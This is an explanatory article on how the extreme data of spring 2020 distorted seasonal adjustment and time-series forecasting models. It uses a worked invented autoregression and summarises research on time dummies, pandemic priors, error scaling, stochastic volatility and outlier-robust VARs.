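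In March 2024, BLS moved the claims series to a structural time-series model, which estimates the trend, seasonal pattern, holidays and outliers together and lets the seasonal pattern change over time. A year later it revised the seasonal factors from 2020 onwards. Evidence of leftover distortion since then is thin, and the three sources below don't test whether 2020 is the cause. A pseudonymous blogger, in Angry Bear's *Is Thanksgiving seasonality masking a possible longer term positive regime change* (2025), thought the distortion had largely faded. The following February, Angry Bear's *Unresolved post-pandemic seasonality likely continues in jobless claims* (2026) noted that adjusted claims had risen towards midyear and then fallen in each of the last three years, and seemed to be rising again. KSL's news report *Weekly jobless claims fall unexpectedly, but labor market treading water*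 (2026) also suggested that seasonal adjustment might be holding down the number of people still claiming benefits.

A seasonal pattern that remains after adjustment is called residual seasonality, and it predates the pandemic. The Cleveland Fed's *Residual Seasonality in Some Components of PCE Inflation* (2026) examined seasonally adjusted US consumer prices from 1987 to 2025. Prices of goods other than food and energy rose an average of 0.22 percentage points faster in January than in the preceding December. The gap was already 0.18 points between February 1993 and January 2020, before the pandemic affected the data. Housing prices showed no such pattern. A January jump in recent inflation data is therefore not necessarily a result of COVID-19.

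In *Probabilistic Seasonality*, Saad and Walker (2026) ran X-13 on eight US series, adding one month of data at a time, and tracked revisions to the seasonal effect estimated for the worst month of spring 2020. At first the program treated much of the shock in payrolls, industrial production and retail sales as outliers, and the seasonal effects hardly changed. The largest revision came 33 months later for retail sales, and 37 months later, in May 2023, for payrolls and housing starts. These were automatic runs without the agencies' manual corrections, but such runs closely reproduced the official revisions for five of the series, including payrolls and retail sales. A model trained on adjusted data in 2021 could therefore produce different coefficients if retrained on the same period two years later, even with no change in the raw data.

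Small errors in the seasonal factors can matter for decisions. Hungnes and colleagues give an example from outside the pandemic, in which two changes in the law pushed up Norwegian house prices early in 2022 and 2023. The adjustment program treated this as a stronger seasonal pattern. Published adjusted prices fell by only 0.9% between May and November 2023, but fell by 3.6% when Hungnes and colleagues treated both years as outliers. Norway's central bank raised interest rates that December and said house prices had risen slightly. The distorted factors would also have made an average rise in raw prices in early 2024 appear as no change, instead of the 1.4% gain that the usual seasonal pattern implied.

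Saad and Walker propose that agencies publish how uncertain their seasonal adjustments are. Their method, Seasonal AutoGP, gives a probability distribution over possible seasonal patterns instead of a single estimate. They used it to forecast raw data for the twelve months after each December from 2000 to 2023, and it had smaller errors than X-13 for six of the eight series. For housing starts, the typical error was about 12.4%, compared with 15.7% for X-13. Most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the forecasts also date from before 2020, so the comparison does not measure how much damage the pandemic did.

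The method worked better as a warning, though not at first. In the first month of the shock, its 90% intervals for the revisions of the next six months contained the actual revision for only two of the eight series. Three months later, they did so for seven.

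## How a few extreme months distort a model, and what leaving them out achieves

Statistical agencies rightly leave the collapse of spring 2020 in the seasonally adjusted figures, so anyone who has refitted a forecasting model since then has had to decide how to handle a few extreme values. An invented series shows how much those values can distort a model, and which of them cause the distortion.

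### One rebound against 300 ordinary months

Take a series, measured as its distance from a long-run average, that follows a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. With the average at zero, the least-squares estimate of φ is

estimate = sum of y(t)·y(t−1) ÷ sum of y(t−1)²

Over 300 ordinary months, the lower sum is about 1,579 and the upper sum is about 1,421, and dividing the upper by the lower gives 0.9. The series then goes 0, −60, −20, −10, 0, which adds four pairs of months to the sample.

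| Last month | This month | Product | Last month squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| −60 | −20 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| −20 | −10 | 200 | 400 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | | 1,400 | 4,100 |

The estimate becomes (1,421 + 1,400)/(1,579 + 4,100), or about 0.50.

The formula averages the ratio of each month's value to the previous month's, weighting each ratio by the square of the previous month's value. The rebound from −60 to −20 has a ratio of one third and a weight of 3,600, more than twice the combined weight of the 300 ordinary months. The collapse itself has no effect on φ because the month before it was normal, but it raises the estimated size of the errors from 1 to about 3.8.

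The refitted model then forecasts poorly in quiet times. When the series is 10 away from its average, the gap shrinks to about 5.3 in six months, but the model forecasts a gap of 0.15. Its 95% prediction interval for the next month is about ±7.5 instead of ±2.

A different path would have pushed φ the other way. If the analyst refits the model in the middle of the crisis, when the new values are 0, −30, −60 and −50, the estimate is 1.02. Econometricians call such a model explosive because its forecasts move ever further from the average. From −50, it predicts −66 a year later.

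Dropping all four pairs restores the estimates of 0.9 and 1. Dropping only the three pairs in which −60, −20 or −10 is the new value gives an estimate of 0.85 instead of 0.9, because −10 is still in the sample as the previous value in the fourth pair. In a model with twelve lags, each extreme month appears as a past value in the equations for the next twelve months.

An extreme value also enters the forecast directly when it is the latest observation, even if it is excluded from the training sample. With the correct φ of 0.9, the forecast made when the series stood at −60 is −54 for the next month and −32 for six months ahead, but the series was back at its average after three months. The coefficient describes ordinary shocks correctly, but this one faded faster. The distorted estimate of 0.50 would have forecast this recovery much better, since it was estimated from the same recovery, but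 it would do much worse in the next ordinary downturn.

### Three quarters of data and euro-area inflation

The same arithmetic applies to real models, which have more variables. In a European Central Bank working paper, *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, Bobeica and Hartwig (2021) estimated the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to slack (unused capacity in the economy). They used 40 versions of the equation, each with one of four measures of slack and either one of nine measures of expected inflation or none. They fitted each version to data up to the end of 2019, and again with the first three quarters of 2020 added.

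Adding the three extra quarters cut the estimated effect of slack on inflation by around 40–50%, even though the samples went back to 1995 or 1999. In a simplified version with only the output gap (the difference between actual and sustainable output) and past inflation, the coefficient on the gap fell from 0.078 to 0.055. Output had collapsed while inflation had barely moved, and these few observations influenced the estimate so strongly that they made slack appear to have little effect on inflation.

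The changes in the coefficients were not statistically significant, and Bobeica and Hartwig warned that later revisions to estimates of slack could alter them again. Even so, with the assumed future path of the economy held fixed, the new coefficients lowered the inflation forecasts of equations that measured slack by GDP or unemployment, and raised those of equations that used the output gap. The average forecast over all the versions hardly changed, so averaging many equations gave forecasters some protection. Letting the coefficients drift over time gave no protection, because the new data then shifted estimates of the coefficients throughout their history, and by more than in the fixed version.

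Bobeica and Hartwig then examined a VAR of seven quarterly series starting in 1980. Only GDP and the euro area's share of world GDP had moved by unprecedented amounts in 2020, but this was enough to change the estimated links between all seven series. With the second quarter of 2020 in the sample, a shock to GDP appeared to last longer and to have a weaker effect on inflation and financial variables. Adding the third quarter changed the estimates further. Forecasts from the end of 2020 also shifted visibly, although they started from identical data and only their coefficients differed.

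How much the extreme months distort a VAR depends partly on its prior. Large VARs have so many coefficients that economists usually estimate them by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, an initial assumption about where the coefficients lie. The common Minnesota prior assumes that each series is roughly a random walk, and pulls the coefficients towards that pattern unless the data provide strong evidence against it. With a weak prior, the seven-series VAR became explosive. A VAR with 23 series also became explosive under the standard prior when the sample ended in mid-2020, and a stronger prior made it more stable. However, a very strong prior also suppresses the information in the data.

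Bobeica and Hartwig preferred a VAR whose errors have fatter tails than a normal distribution, which kept the coefficients steady. But their published article, *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling* (2023), reports that the sizeable forecast gains during the pandemic came from information outside the model, such as professional forecasters' expectations.

### Distortion through the prior

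*Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19* (Hartwig, 2022) showed that pandemic data can also distort the prior. To decide how tightly the prior should hold the coefficients, software first fits a separate autoregression to each series and uses the typical size of the errors to measure how much the series usually varies. The larger that number, the tighter the prior on the coefficients attached to the series' past values. In the invented series above, the number rises from 1 to 3.8, which makes the prior's range for those coefficients nearly four times narrower.

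In Hartwig's US data, this automatic updating produced a very tight prior for the series that measure real activity. The tight prior weakened the estimated links between variables and made the model fit the historical data much worse. Forecasts of real activity improved early in the pandemic, but inflation forecasts got worse. With the updated prior, a VAR of 20 series did not capture the inflationary pressure of 2021.

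An analyst could therefore remove the extreme months from the main estimation but still let them affect the model through the prior. Setting the prior on data from before 2020 can prevent this. Hartwig instead recommends measuring variation with medians, so that a few extreme errors among hundreds have little effect and later observations can still contribute to the prior.

### One dummy for each disrupted month

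The one-month outlier terms that statistical offices used to protect their seasonal factors can also go into a VAR, where economists call them time dummies. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, a Federal Reserve Board discussion paper, added six of them to a monthly VAR:

Y(t) = c + d₁D₁(t) + … + d₆D₆(t) + A₁Y(t−1) + … + A₁₂Y(t−12) + u(t)

Y(t) contains the month's values of eight US series, including employment, unemployment, consumption, prices and the S&P 500. D₁ to D₆ are the dummies for the months from March to August 2020. Each d holds eight numbers, one per series, so the pandemic can affect each series by a different amount and at different times. If the d's can take any value, each one absorbs the whole error for its month, and that month's equation no longer affects the coefficients in A₁ to A₁₂. The extreme values still appear as past values in the equations for the following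 twelve months, as the −10 did in the invented series.

The six months were about 1% of a sample running from January 1975 to March 2022. Cascaldi-Garcia estimated the VAR with and without the dummies. Leaving them out hardly changed the coefficients of the S&P 500 and consumer prices, but it changed those of employment and unemployment a great deal and made them much less certain. For consumption, the ranges of plausible estimates with and without the dummies barely overlapped.

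As of March 2022, the model without dummies predicted that unemployment would start to rise almost at once, while the model with dummies predicted that it would fall for about eight months before rising. A central bank deciding how fast to raise interest rates would have drawn very different conclusions from the two forecasts.

Estimates of cause and effect changed too. When Cascaldi-Garcia simulated a rise in the premium that investors demand for holding corporate bonds, employment fell by about 0.15% within two months in the model without dummies, but took about nine months to fall that far in the model with them.

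These comparisons show that six months of data can change the estimates, but not which estimates are right, because nobody knows the true coefficients of the US economy. Cascaldi-Garcia ran a simulation with known coefficients, four series and 600 periods. In period 501, simultaneous shocks of 5 to 20 standard deviations hit the series, then died out at different speeds. For the series with the smallest and shortest shock, both methods produced a range of estimates containing the true coefficient. For the hardest-hit series, only the version with dummies did. The simulated coefficients stayed the same throughout, so the test confirms that dummies work when a crisis leaves the relations between variables unchanged, but it doesn't show whether they work when a crisis changes those relations.

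The method in the revised paper, Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), lets the analyst keep part of the information from the disrupted months. A single setting, s, controls how freely the dummies can move. When s is close to zero, the dummies absorb the disrupted months completely, and when s is large, they stay near zero and those months count like any others. For values in between, the formulas imply that a disrupted month's equation gets s²/(1 + s²) of the weight of an ordinary one.

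Cascaldi-Garcia chose s by the marginal likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed data, given its prior. The best value for the US data was 0.05, a weight of about 1/400. Giving all four pairs of the invented series that weight produces an estimate of 0.896, so using the best value is almost the same as leaving the pairs out. In the simulation, however, the small difference mattered for the hardest-hit series. When the dummies absorbed everything, that series' true coefficient was almost outside the estimated range, but at the best value of s it was within the range.

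The marginal likelihood is not always a reliable guide. In Bobeica and Hartwig's VAR of 23 series, it was higher for the prior that made the model explosive than for one that kept it stable. A further revision of *Pandemic Priors* in February 2024 added priors chosen by forecasting performance and a comparison on data not used for estimation. It reported that its method forecast more accurately than the alternatives.

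### A VAR that skipped the first months

Schorfheide and Song (2021) ran the most direct test of leaving out the extreme months during the pandemic itself. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, they reused a model they had built years earlier and deliberately kept its structure unchanged. The model combines eight monthly series, such as unemployment and industrial production, with three quarterly ones, including GDP. It runs monthly and treats monthly GDP as an unknown that must average to the published quarterly figure.

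This design makes it easy to exclude extreme months, because a model that already fills in missing values can treat any month's figures as missing. Unlike adding a time dummy, this also keeps the extreme values out of the equations for later months, which use the model's own estimates instead.

Schorfheide and Song published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using coefficients estimated on data from 1964 to January 2020. They compared these forecasts with the median forecast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters.

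The model did badly at first. At the end of April 2020, most of its data ran only to March:

| Second quarter of 2020 | Forecast, end of April | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth on the previous quarter | −2.8% | −9.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 13.1% |

The professionals forecast GDP much more accurately. They had up to two more weeks of news and could use judgement about what a lockdown does to an economy.

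When the April figures arrived a month later, the model's forecasts became far too pessimistic. Shocks to output and employment had lasted a long time in its historical data, so it now predicted that GDP would remain 15–20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. In fact, GDP recovered to its late-2019 level over that period and unemployment fell below 6%. This was the second problem from the invented series. Excluding the pandemic from the training sample kept the coefficients reasonable for ordinary shocks, but it could not prevent a bad forecast when the model applied them to an extreme latest value.

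Including the pandemic data made the forecast even worse. When Schorfheide and Song re-estimated the model in May 2020 with all the available data, its central forecast put GDP more than 40% below the December 2019 level by the fourth quarter, compared with about 20% using only data up to January. The prediction intervals were also far wider. By June the two versions' forecasts had moved closer together.

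From July 2020, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the professionals', and more accurate for output. The July forecast predicted that GDP and industrial production would return to their late-2019 levels in the second half of 2021, which was roughly right. The survey median for both was 3–5% lower. The July forecast for unemployment was too high, and the actual rate fell below the 90% prediction interval. This fits the unusually fast fall in US unemployment that Stock and Watson documented. At the end of 2020, the model and survey forecasts for 2021 inflation were both around 2%, and neither predicted its rise.

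Schorfheide and Song concluded that analysts should drop the data from March to June 2020 and include later months, and the journal version (2024) keeps this conclusion. The conclusion rests on one recession and seventeen monthly forecasts. These were too few for meaningful averages, so they judged the forecasts from charts. The comparison with the survey was also uneven, because model forecasts made late in a quarter used much more recent data than the professionals had when they answered.

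The good forecasts from July onwards show that a model estimated before the pandemic remained usable, but they are weaker evidence that including the extreme months would have done harm. In January and July 2021, Schorfheide and Song compared three versions of the model: one estimated with all the data, one with no data after January 2020, and one with only March–June 2020 left out. The central forecasts were very similar, but the prediction intervals were widest with all the data and narrowest with no data after January 2020.

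Cascaldi-Garcia, by contrast, still found opposite forecasts for unemployment in 2022, so the effect of the same few months varies considerably between models. Bobeica and Hartwig's results suggest that the strength of the prior is one reason. The choice of series is another. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), which scores language models' estimates of economic indicators, uses weights from a regression with sixteen coefficients. Re-estimating the regression without the early pandemic changed the sign of only the coefficient on the unemployment rate and left the ranking of the language models almost unchanged. Estimating a model with and without the extreme months takes little work and shows whether leaving them out matters.

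### Choosing the months to exclude

The start of the excluded period is easy to choose, but researchers have chosen very different end dates. Schorfheide and Song end it in June 2020 and Cascaldi-Garcia in August. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) marked off the period in which the largest squared forecast error of any model exceeded five times the median, which ran from the first quarter of 2020 through the last quarter of 2021. An index of US activity in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) shows full recovery in September 2021.

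Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Growth rates can return to their usual range long before levels do, and a model can start forecasting well while the economy is still depressed. The series also differ in how long they were abnormal. In Cascaldi-Garcia's estimates, the S&P 500 behaved abnormally only in March 2020, but employment did so in all six months. Excluding data only up to June or August 2020 would also leave in the sample the second collapse of British rail travel in early 2021.

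Hartwig objects that studies are hard to compare when each researcher chooses the end date. Ending the sample before the pandemic avoids that choice, but it discards every later observation, and the amount of discarded data grows each year.

A rule based on the size of each value could replace judgement. One common rule, which McCracken and Ng applied to a large US dataset, removes any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median. The interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the values, is about 3.1 for the ordinary months of the invented series, so the rule would remove −60 but keep −20, and the estimate of φ would be 0.78. A stricter limit of six ranges, which the Chicago Fed's activity index used before 2020, would also remove −20 and give 0.85. Such rules remove the worst month but can miss the abnormal recovery after it, which also distorts the coefficients.

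*Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) applies the ten-range rule to every period except the pandemic. It argues that ordinary outliers are isolated, whereas the pandemic affected most series at once, so treating it as a set of separate outliers would discard important economic information. Users can either leave the pandemic data unchanged or treat series such as industrial production as missing for all of 2020 and 2021 and fill them in from prices and financial data. The second option assumes that prices and markets kept their usual relation to production during those two years, which is doubtful because output collapsed while inflation hardly reacted.

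### What exclusion throws away

Schorfheide and Song state that excluding the extreme months makes sense if the pandemic was an exceptionally large shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before. If the pandemic changed how the economy works, the newest observations should stay in the model, and the older ones may deserve less weight. A forecaster in 2020 could not know which was true, and excluding the data removes evidence that would help to decide.

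Extreme data can distort an estimate when they follow a different rule from the rest of the sample, but they are extremely informative when they follow the same one. If the invented series had recovered along the path −60, −54, −48.6, −43.7, as φ = 0.9 implies, the same number of pandemic months would have had more than five times the combined weight of the 300 ordinary ones, and all of that weight would have supported the correct value.

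The disrupted months also contain information about risk. A model fitted to the invented series without them has errors of size 1 and puts the probability of another fall to −60 at practically zero, although one has just happened. According to Bobeica and Hartwig, when Carriero and colleagues gave every month from March 2020 its own dummy variable, the prediction intervals were implausibly narrow.

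*Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) shows the value of keeping such events in a model that can represent them. It tested VARs with a flexible error distribution on US data from 1977 to early 2022, scoring them by the probability they had assigned to the actual outcomes. The flexible VARs beat the standard model over the whole period, but most of the gain came from the financial crisis and the pandemic. These models assign more probability to extreme outcomes once their training sample contains similar ones.

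Some researchers also leave the extreme months out when they score forecasts. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) omitted all forecasts made between March and June 2020 from its comparison for 2020–2022, a choice it called "based exclusively on simplicity". The econometric models still sometimes made large errors, mainly in the second half of 2020. Schorfheide and Song recommend judging the first months of the pandemic separately, because later performance is probably a better guide to the future. That is reasonable when choosing a model for ordinary years, but the resulting scores leave out the months when forecasts were furthest off.

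## Downweighting the pandemic months

Cascaldi-Garcia's best-fitting model gave each disrupted month about 1/400 of the weight of an ordinary one. Lenza and Primiceri had reached weights of roughly that size in August 2020 using a different method. They assumed the coefficients stayed the same while the errors temporarily became much larger, and they estimated how much larger.

### Scaling the errors

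Their VAR differs from a standard one only in its last term:

y(t) = c + B₁y(t−1) + … + Bₚy(t−p) + s(t)·ε(t)

The scale factor s(t) multiplies the errors ε(t), whose typical size is the same throughout. Before March 2020, s(t) equals 1. For March, April and May 2020, it takes a separate value each month, estimated from the data.

If the scales are known, the analyst can divide both sides of the equation by s(t):

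y(t)/s(t) = c/s(t) + B₁y(t−1)/s(t) + … + ε(t)

The errors now have their usual size in every month, so the usual estimation methods work on the divided data. Because least squares uses squares, a month with scale s counts 1/s² as much as an ordinary month. (A large s means a small weight here, the reverse of the setting s in *Pandemic Priors*.)

In the invented series from the last section, φ was 0.9, but four pairs of months lowered the estimate to 0.50. In the table, each pair's scale equals the size of its error.

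| Last month | This month | Error if φ = 0.9 | Weight | Weighted product | Weighted square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −60 | 1/3,600 | 0 | 0 |
| −60 | −20 | +34 | 1/1,156 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| −20 | −10 | +8 | 1/64 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| −10 | 0 | +9 | 1/81 | 0 | 1.2 |

The estimate becomes (1,421 + 4.2)/(1,579 + 10.6), or about 0.90. The rebound from −60 to −20 now hardly matters.

This calculation found the errors using the true φ, which no analyst knows. But an analyst can estimate the scales and the coefficients together. For a single series whose ordinary errors have size 1, the most likely scale for a month is the size of that month's error, because a smaller scale makes the error too improbable and a larger one spreads the probability over too wide a range. The analyst can start from the distorted estimate of 0.50, calculate the errors, set each month's scale to the size of its error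 (or to 1 if the error is smaller), refit, and repeat. The first three rounds give estimates for φ of 0.81, 0.89 and 0.90.

Lenza and Primiceri estimated scales of about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, using US data on unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The corresponding weights are 1/289, 1/4,900 and 1/400. Their prior barely influenced these estimates because it allowed for extreme values, with a 10% probability of a scale above 10 and a 1% probability of a scale above 100.

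### How long the errors stay large

A forecast also needs scales for months that have not happened yet. From June 2020 on, Lenza and Primiceri let the excess over 1 shrink by a constant proportion each month. With k counting the months since May and a May scale of 20,

s = 1 + (20 − 1)·ρ^k

If ρ is 0.8, the scale is about 6 after six months and 2.3 after twelve. A one-month prediction interval for November 2020 would therefore be about six times as wide as before the pandemic.

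In May 2020 there were no later data to estimate ρ, so its value came entirely from the prior, which was centred near 0.8. Later observations could correct it. The formula also allows the scale only to fall, and Lenza and Primiceri noted that a second wave might require extending it.

Lenza and Primiceri compared three treatments of the spring months of 2020. When they treated the months as ordinary data, the simulated effects of a surprise rise in unemployment exploded, and the estimated prior became much looser, because only very flexible coefficients could fit such large movements. When they scaled up the volatility of the shocks in those months, the effects looked sensible and were very similar to those from a model that left the three months out. They concluded that dropping the data was acceptable for estimating the coefficients.

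They did not think dropping the pandemic months was acceptable for forecasting. They took the consensus unemployment forecast of June 2020 (9% at the end of that year and 7% at the end of 2021) and used each model to predict consumption, employment and prices conditional on it. The model estimated up to February 2020 gave narrow intervals, especially for consumption over the next few months. The scaled model gave much wider ones and a faster rebound. The consensus was far too pessimistic, since unemployment was already down to 6.9% in October 2020. The exercise therefore compares the models' uncertainty but cannot test their accuracy.

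Lenza and Primiceri wrote in their 2020 abstract that disregarding the recent data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty". The milder wording is easier to defend, because in 2020 the extra width of the forecast intervals for June and later months came from the assumed decay in volatility, which no data yet supported. But leaving out the spring months means assuming that errors return to normal at once, which was an even stronger assumption in the middle of a pandemic.

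Another simplification is that all series share one scale. Lenza and Primiceri called this a reasonable approximation when every variable was moving by record amounts. But in Stock and Watson's data, some series fell far more than others. If employment and consumption push the April scale up to 70, the April price data also get a weight of 1/4,900, even if prices moved almost normally.

### Why ordinary stochastic volatility expects a crisis to last

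Many forecasters already had models in which the typical size of the errors could change. In a standard stochastic volatility model, the logarithm of each series' error variance follows a random walk:

log variance(t) = log variance(t−1) + shock

The model automatically gives less weight to volatile months, so forecasters don't have to specify when a crisis began. It works well for slow changes in volatility, such as the long calm in the US economy from the mid-1980s to 2007. But it treats volatility as a random walk, and the best forecast of a random walk is its latest value. If errors suddenly become thirty times as large, the model predicts that they will stay about that large next month and next year.

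Lenza and Primiceri also pointed out that a random-walk model of volatility would struggle to follow the pandemic if it was fitted to decades in which volatility had never more than doubled or tripled from one month to the next. Álvarez and Odendahl (2022), in *Data Outliers and Bayesian VARs in the Euro Area*, fitted a VAR with stochastic volatility to ten quarterly euro area series, first up to the end of 2019 and then with seven more quarters. With the extra quarters, the estimated volatility of GDP started to climb well before 2020, so the model needed a smaller jump to reach its pandemic level. The added data also considerably raised the volatility estimates for the financial crisis and the early 1990s.

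### Adding one-month spikes

Carriero and colleagues kept the random walk for lasting changes and, for spikes, added a second multiplier that Stock and Watson had used in a 2016 model of inflation. Each series has its own multiplier every month. It is usually 1, but with a small probability p it is a random number between 2 and 20. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) explains that the upper limit is as high as 20 because of the pandemic. The multipliers are independent from month to month, so a spike in April does not make one in May more likely.

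The model estimates p for each series, starting from a prior of one outlier every four years. The estimate was 3.2% for real income, or about one month in 31, because tax changes and government payments have often made income jump. It was 1.1% for payrolls and 0.3% for housing starts.

In the version that Carriero and colleagues recommend, the errors also follow a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution. The lower its "degrees of freedom", the more common large errors are. With 3 degrees of freedom, an error more than five times the distribution's scale occurs about once in 65 observations, compared with about once in 1.7 million under a normal distribution. About half the series had an estimate of 3, and six had estimates above 20, which is close to normal.

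Fat-tailed errors reduce the weight on extreme months even without the multipliers, because a large error is a sign that the month was volatile. With 3 degrees of freedom, the weight is 4/(3 + e²), where e is the error in units of the distribution's scale. The weight is 1 for an error of size 1 and about 1/290 for an error of 34. Applying these weights to the four disrupted pairs in the invented series gives a φ of about 0.89. Bobeica and Hartwig's preferred remedy for the euro area relies on the same mechanism.

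Fat-tailed errors widen a model's intervals even in normal times, because the model always allows for extreme errors. *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* (2020) tried Student-t errors in a model that estimates current GDP growth from internet searches and other indicators. The intervals then extended low enough to include the pandemic trough, but they were very wide even before the pandemic, and the model still had difficulty with the rebound.

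### What the spikes did to forecasts in 2020

Carriero and colleagues estimated their models on 16 monthly US series from March 1959 to March 2021. The table shows the peak volatility they estimated for payroll growth in 2020 and how much of it each model treated as lasting. Before the pandemic, all the estimates were below 10.

| Model | Peak volatility | Peak of the lasting part |
|---|---|---|
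| Stochastic volatility | 60 | 60 |
| With spikes and fat tails | 90 | 12 |
| Extreme values treated as missing | 8 | 8 |

The model with spikes assigned the largest error to April but predicted far smaller errors afterwards than the standard model did, so its intervals for later months were narrower. In September the standard model's volatility was still about 20, and the model forecast that it would stay there.

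Allowing volatility to vary made more difference to the central forecasts than how it varied. With data up to April, a VAR with constant volatility predicted that payrolls would shrink in May at an annual rate of 136%. The predicted rate of decline was 17.8% with standard stochastic volatility and 20.1% with the version that allowed for spikes and fat tails. Employers actually added jobs in May. Both of these models still predicted a decline because downweighting April reduced its distortion of the coefficients, but the forecast still started from April's collapsed payrolls.

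The third model in the table deals with the starting point too. It treats any value more than five interquartile ranges from its series' median as missing, and replaces it with an estimate based on the other data. This also makes most of its intervals very narrow, because it removes the outliers and then assumes that there will be no more. (For unemployment in September and December 2020, its intervals were wider than those of the model with spikes.)

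A year of data is too short for comparing average forecast errors, so Carriero and colleagues added up the log probabilities that each model had assigned to the next month's outcome. From March 2020 to February 2021, the version with spikes and normal errors scored best, followed by the one with spikes and fat tails. The missing-data version scored about 950 points below standard stochastic volatility, and constant volatility scored even lower. Almost all of the spike versions' advantage over standard stochastic volatility came between March and June 2020.

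Carriero and colleagues also tried a single multiplier for all 16 series, much like Lenza and Primiceri's common scale, but saw no advantage in it. It flagged March to June 2020 and virtually nothing before the pandemic, so it missed the outliers that occur in one series at a time.

### Do outlier models help in ordinary years?

A model that improves forecasts for four months but worsens them for the rest would be a poor permanent choice. Carriero and colleagues found that, for forecasts made between 1975 and 2017, standard stochastic volatility and their recommended version produced almost the same central forecasts. The recommended version's density forecasts were 2–6% better a year ahead and up to 15% better two years ahead, with the largest gains for real income. These tests used data as revised up to 2021, not the figures available at the time. Standard stochastic volatility fitted best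 in the calm period from 1985 to 2007.

The version with normal errors fitted the data better, but the researchers recommended adding fat tails because this gave slightly better density forecasts at long horizons. The measure of fit depends much more heavily on rare extreme outcomes than their measure of forecast accuracy does.

*Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) also supports modelling spikes. It fitted the version with normal errors to datasets of 7, 15 and 30 series and found the multiplier useful even before the pandemic. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* provides further support, since its flexible VARs beat a standard model that already had stochastic volatility.

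Álvarez and Odendahl reached the opposite conclusion for the euro area. Their method combines a multiplier for each series with one that all the series share. When the sample included seven quarters from 2020 and 2021, the coefficients stayed close to those estimated on data up to 2019, as intended. But when they also allowed for outliers before 2020, the density forecasts for that period became considerably worse. Central forecasts improved slightly for some series if volatility was otherwise constant, and hardly changed if it varied. They therefore advise allowing for outliers only on dates fixed in advance around the start of the pandemic.

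The disagreement may be partly due to sample size. The euro-area sample had about 140 quarters before the pandemic, while the US sample had more than 700 months, which makes it easier to estimate how often outliers occur. The two studies also use different series and scale the errors differently. The euro-area result, which favours fixing the dates, is more relevant to short quarterly samples.

### Nineteen models after 2020

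Most of these tests end in 2021 or earlier. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) compared 19 VARs on forecasts made from the fourth quarter of 2020 onwards, with data up to the third quarter of 2025. All the models used ten quarterly US series, including GDP, taxes, interest rates and prices, and were trained on samples that covered the pandemic.

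The table shows six of the models. The density score is the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the outcomes, so values closer to zero are better. The point error measures how large a model's misses are relative to a simple benchmark's, so lower values are better.

| Model | Density score, 1 quarter | Density score, 1 year | Point error, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | −15.08 | −18.23 | 1.45 |
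| Constant volatility, Student-t errors | −14.11 | −17.21 | 1.38 |
| Stochastic volatility | −13.21 | −17.11 | 1.39 |
| Stochastic volatility, Student-t errors | −13.41 | −17.63 | 1.38 |
| Lenza and Primiceri's scales | −16.19 | −18.76 | 1.39 |
| The same model without the scales | −15.94 | −17.80 | 1.31 |

Adding Lenza and Primiceri's scales to the model worsened its density forecasts at both horizons and its one-year point forecasts. The unscaled model had the lowest one-year point error of all 19 models. This counts against the argument that untreated pandemic data ruin a VAR, but it does not refute the earlier results. The first forecast came after the worst quarters, the data were quarterly, and the prior may have kept the unscaled model stable. By the fourth quarter of 2020, the sample also included the rebound, which Lenza and Primiceri did not have in May.

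Stochastic volatility gave the best density forecasts. Shang and colleagues report that Student-t errors also helped on average, but in their results the benefit depended on how the model treated volatility. Among pairs of models that differed only in the errors, Student-t errors gave clear improvements in both pairs with constant volatility, but made the one-quarter density score slightly worse in all six pairs with stochastic volatility. If the error size can already change over time, the fat tails of Student-t errors add little in a period without another shock like that of April 2020.

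The evaluation covers at most 19 one-quarter forecasts, so small differences between models mean little. It also includes neither a model with Carriero and colleagues' multipliers nor one that leaves out the pandemic quarters.

Another recent approach lets volatility change the central forecast as well as the interval, since firms, for example, invest less when the outlook is uncertain. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, tested this on 20 quarterly US series. A simple version forecast better than a standard stochastic volatility VAR during the pandemic, and a more elaborate one did better during the 2008 financial crisis. Because a different version did better in each crisis, it is hard to say which one a forecaster should use in the next.

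### The New York Fed rebuilds its nowcast

A nowcast estimates GDP growth in the current quarter before the official figure appears. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published one every week from April 2016, using a dynamic factor model, until it suspended publication in September 2021. The bank attributed the suspension to uncertainty around the pandemic (New York Fed, 2023). *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) explains that extreme movements in the input data had made the model hard to estimate. The bank resumed publication on 8 September 2023 with a new version.

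The new model has stochastic volatility in the common factors and in the part of each series they don't explain. Like Carriero and colleagues' model, it has multipliers for one-month outliers, but their values range from 2 to 5 instead of 2 to 20. An additional factor, active only from March to September 2020, captures movements specific to the pandemic. Because volatility can now change over time, the bank estimates the model on all the data since 1985, rather than only the latest 15 years as before.

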